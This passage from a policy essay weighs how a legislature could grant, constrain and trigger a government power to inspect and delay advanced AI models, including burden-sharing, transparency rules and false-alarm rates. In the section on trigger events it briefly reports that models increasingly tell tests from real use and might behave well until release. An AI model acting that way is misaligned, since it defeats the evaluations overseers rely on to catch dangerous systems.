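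### The same reasoning for fears of repurposing

Much of this reasoning also applies to government abuse. Officials decide what to disclose about themselves, and it is hard to measure what companies leave unsaid because they fear an agency. The first serious abuse may follow a long period of restraint, and the claim that nobody has proven any abuse helps officials who want a power. A supporter of the power who accepts laboratory studies and theory as evidence of catastrophic risk can't consistently demand court-tested proof of repurposing.

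The bar for critics shouldn't fall quite as far, though, because governments have used security powers for centuries and critics can draw on actual cases. What they can justify with thin evidence is also limited. Casper and colleagues use it to support rules that reveal more about developers. The equivalent for repurposing is rules that reveal more about officials:

| Rule for developers | Equivalent rule for the agency |
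|---|---|
| Register advanced models | Publish a list of inspections and delay orders |
| Let outsiders assess the risks | Let outsiders audit the orders |
| Report serious incidents | Report every request from another agency for the files |
| Protect staff who expose violations | Protect inspectors who expose an order to target a critic |

A plausible fear should be enough to justify these rules. A critic who wants the legislature to refuse the power needs stronger evidence, for the same reason that a supporter needs stronger evidence for delays than for incident reports.

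### Dividing the burden

Neither side has to prove everything. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) divides the work of justifying an AI system among the company that provides it, the organisation that uses it and an assessor who checks their evidence. A legislature could divide the burden for the inspect-and-delay power in a similar way:

1. The government proves the operational case, that the power works and that milder measures would do worse.
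2. Critics name a mechanism for repurposing: who would do it, which words in the statute would let him, and what he would gain.
3. The government answers with a safeguard and shows why this particular holder couldn't easily get round it.

A critic might point out that the president can fire the agency's head, that the bill doesn't define "catastrophic risk", and that a 90-day delay could keep a model that criticises the president off the market until after an election. The government could respond with a closed list of dangers and a hearing before a judge within five days. If the critic then showed that judges had deferred to similar claims in the Anthropic litigation, the government might have to add an automatic release date. Judge Lin's test for retaliation similarly moved the burden of proof from Anthropic to the government partway through.

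If the arguments about a safeguard are evenly matched, it makes sense for the government to lose, because it writes the bill and can add another safeguard, while the critic can't. An excellent detection rate also shouldn't make up for the lack of an appeal process. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a single average score can hide a serious weakness in this way. It recommends setting standards of evidence before testing where possible, based on how severe and reversible an error would be.

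Critics can abuse this arrangement by inventing mechanisms for repurposing faster than anyone can answer them. Legislators could require critics to support each one with either a past case or a clear motive and legal route. But even a careful critic will miss some. Nobody could have foreseen Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic by reading a statute, because no statute authorised it. General safeguards, such as published reasons and a right of appeal, are therefore worth having even if no critic has named a mechanism they would stop.

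An agency could also abuse its power to demand evidence by ordering test after test to exhaust a company it disliked. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) finds that regulators still lack a method for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate, which leaves more room for their own value judgments. A limit on the number of tests that only a judge could raise would provide some protection.

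### Powers that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also enact a power now but keep it inactive until a stated event occurs. A sceptic who gives the event a 1 per cent chance gives up little by accepting this, because she expects nobody will ever use the power. Someone who expects the event next year gets a law that is ready. The two only have to agree on what officials may do if the event happens, which is why Bommasani's larger group also favours such "if-then" rules.

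Choosing the event is difficult. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened, which is easy to verify but too late if the incident is a pandemic. A dangerous test result could come earlier, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model might behave well until its release.

False alarms are an even bigger problem. In the earlier example, inspectors wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 198 safe models. If one flag were enough to activate the power, a false alarm would almost certainly activate it. If a second team with the same error rates but independent errors had to confirm each flag, the chance of a false trigger would fall to 39 per cent, but the chance of recognising any particular dangerous model would fall from 80 to 64 per cent.

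It also matters who decides that the event has occurred. An agency that wants the power has a reason to find that the event has occurred, and a developer whose tests could activate the power has a reason not to run them. Outside testers could report the result and a judge could confirm it. Because someone has to do the testing before the power can activate, this approach suits powers to delay or halt much better than powers to inspect. The statute should also specify what deactivates the power, or a single bad result could activate it permanently.

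A trigger can protect critics too. The statute could suspend the agency's power to delay models if an independent auditor found that the agency had issued an order for political reasons. But this would work only if the president couldn't easily fire the auditor, and a reckless developer could release a dangerous model during the suspension. A milder version would still allow delays after such a finding, provided a judge ordered each one.
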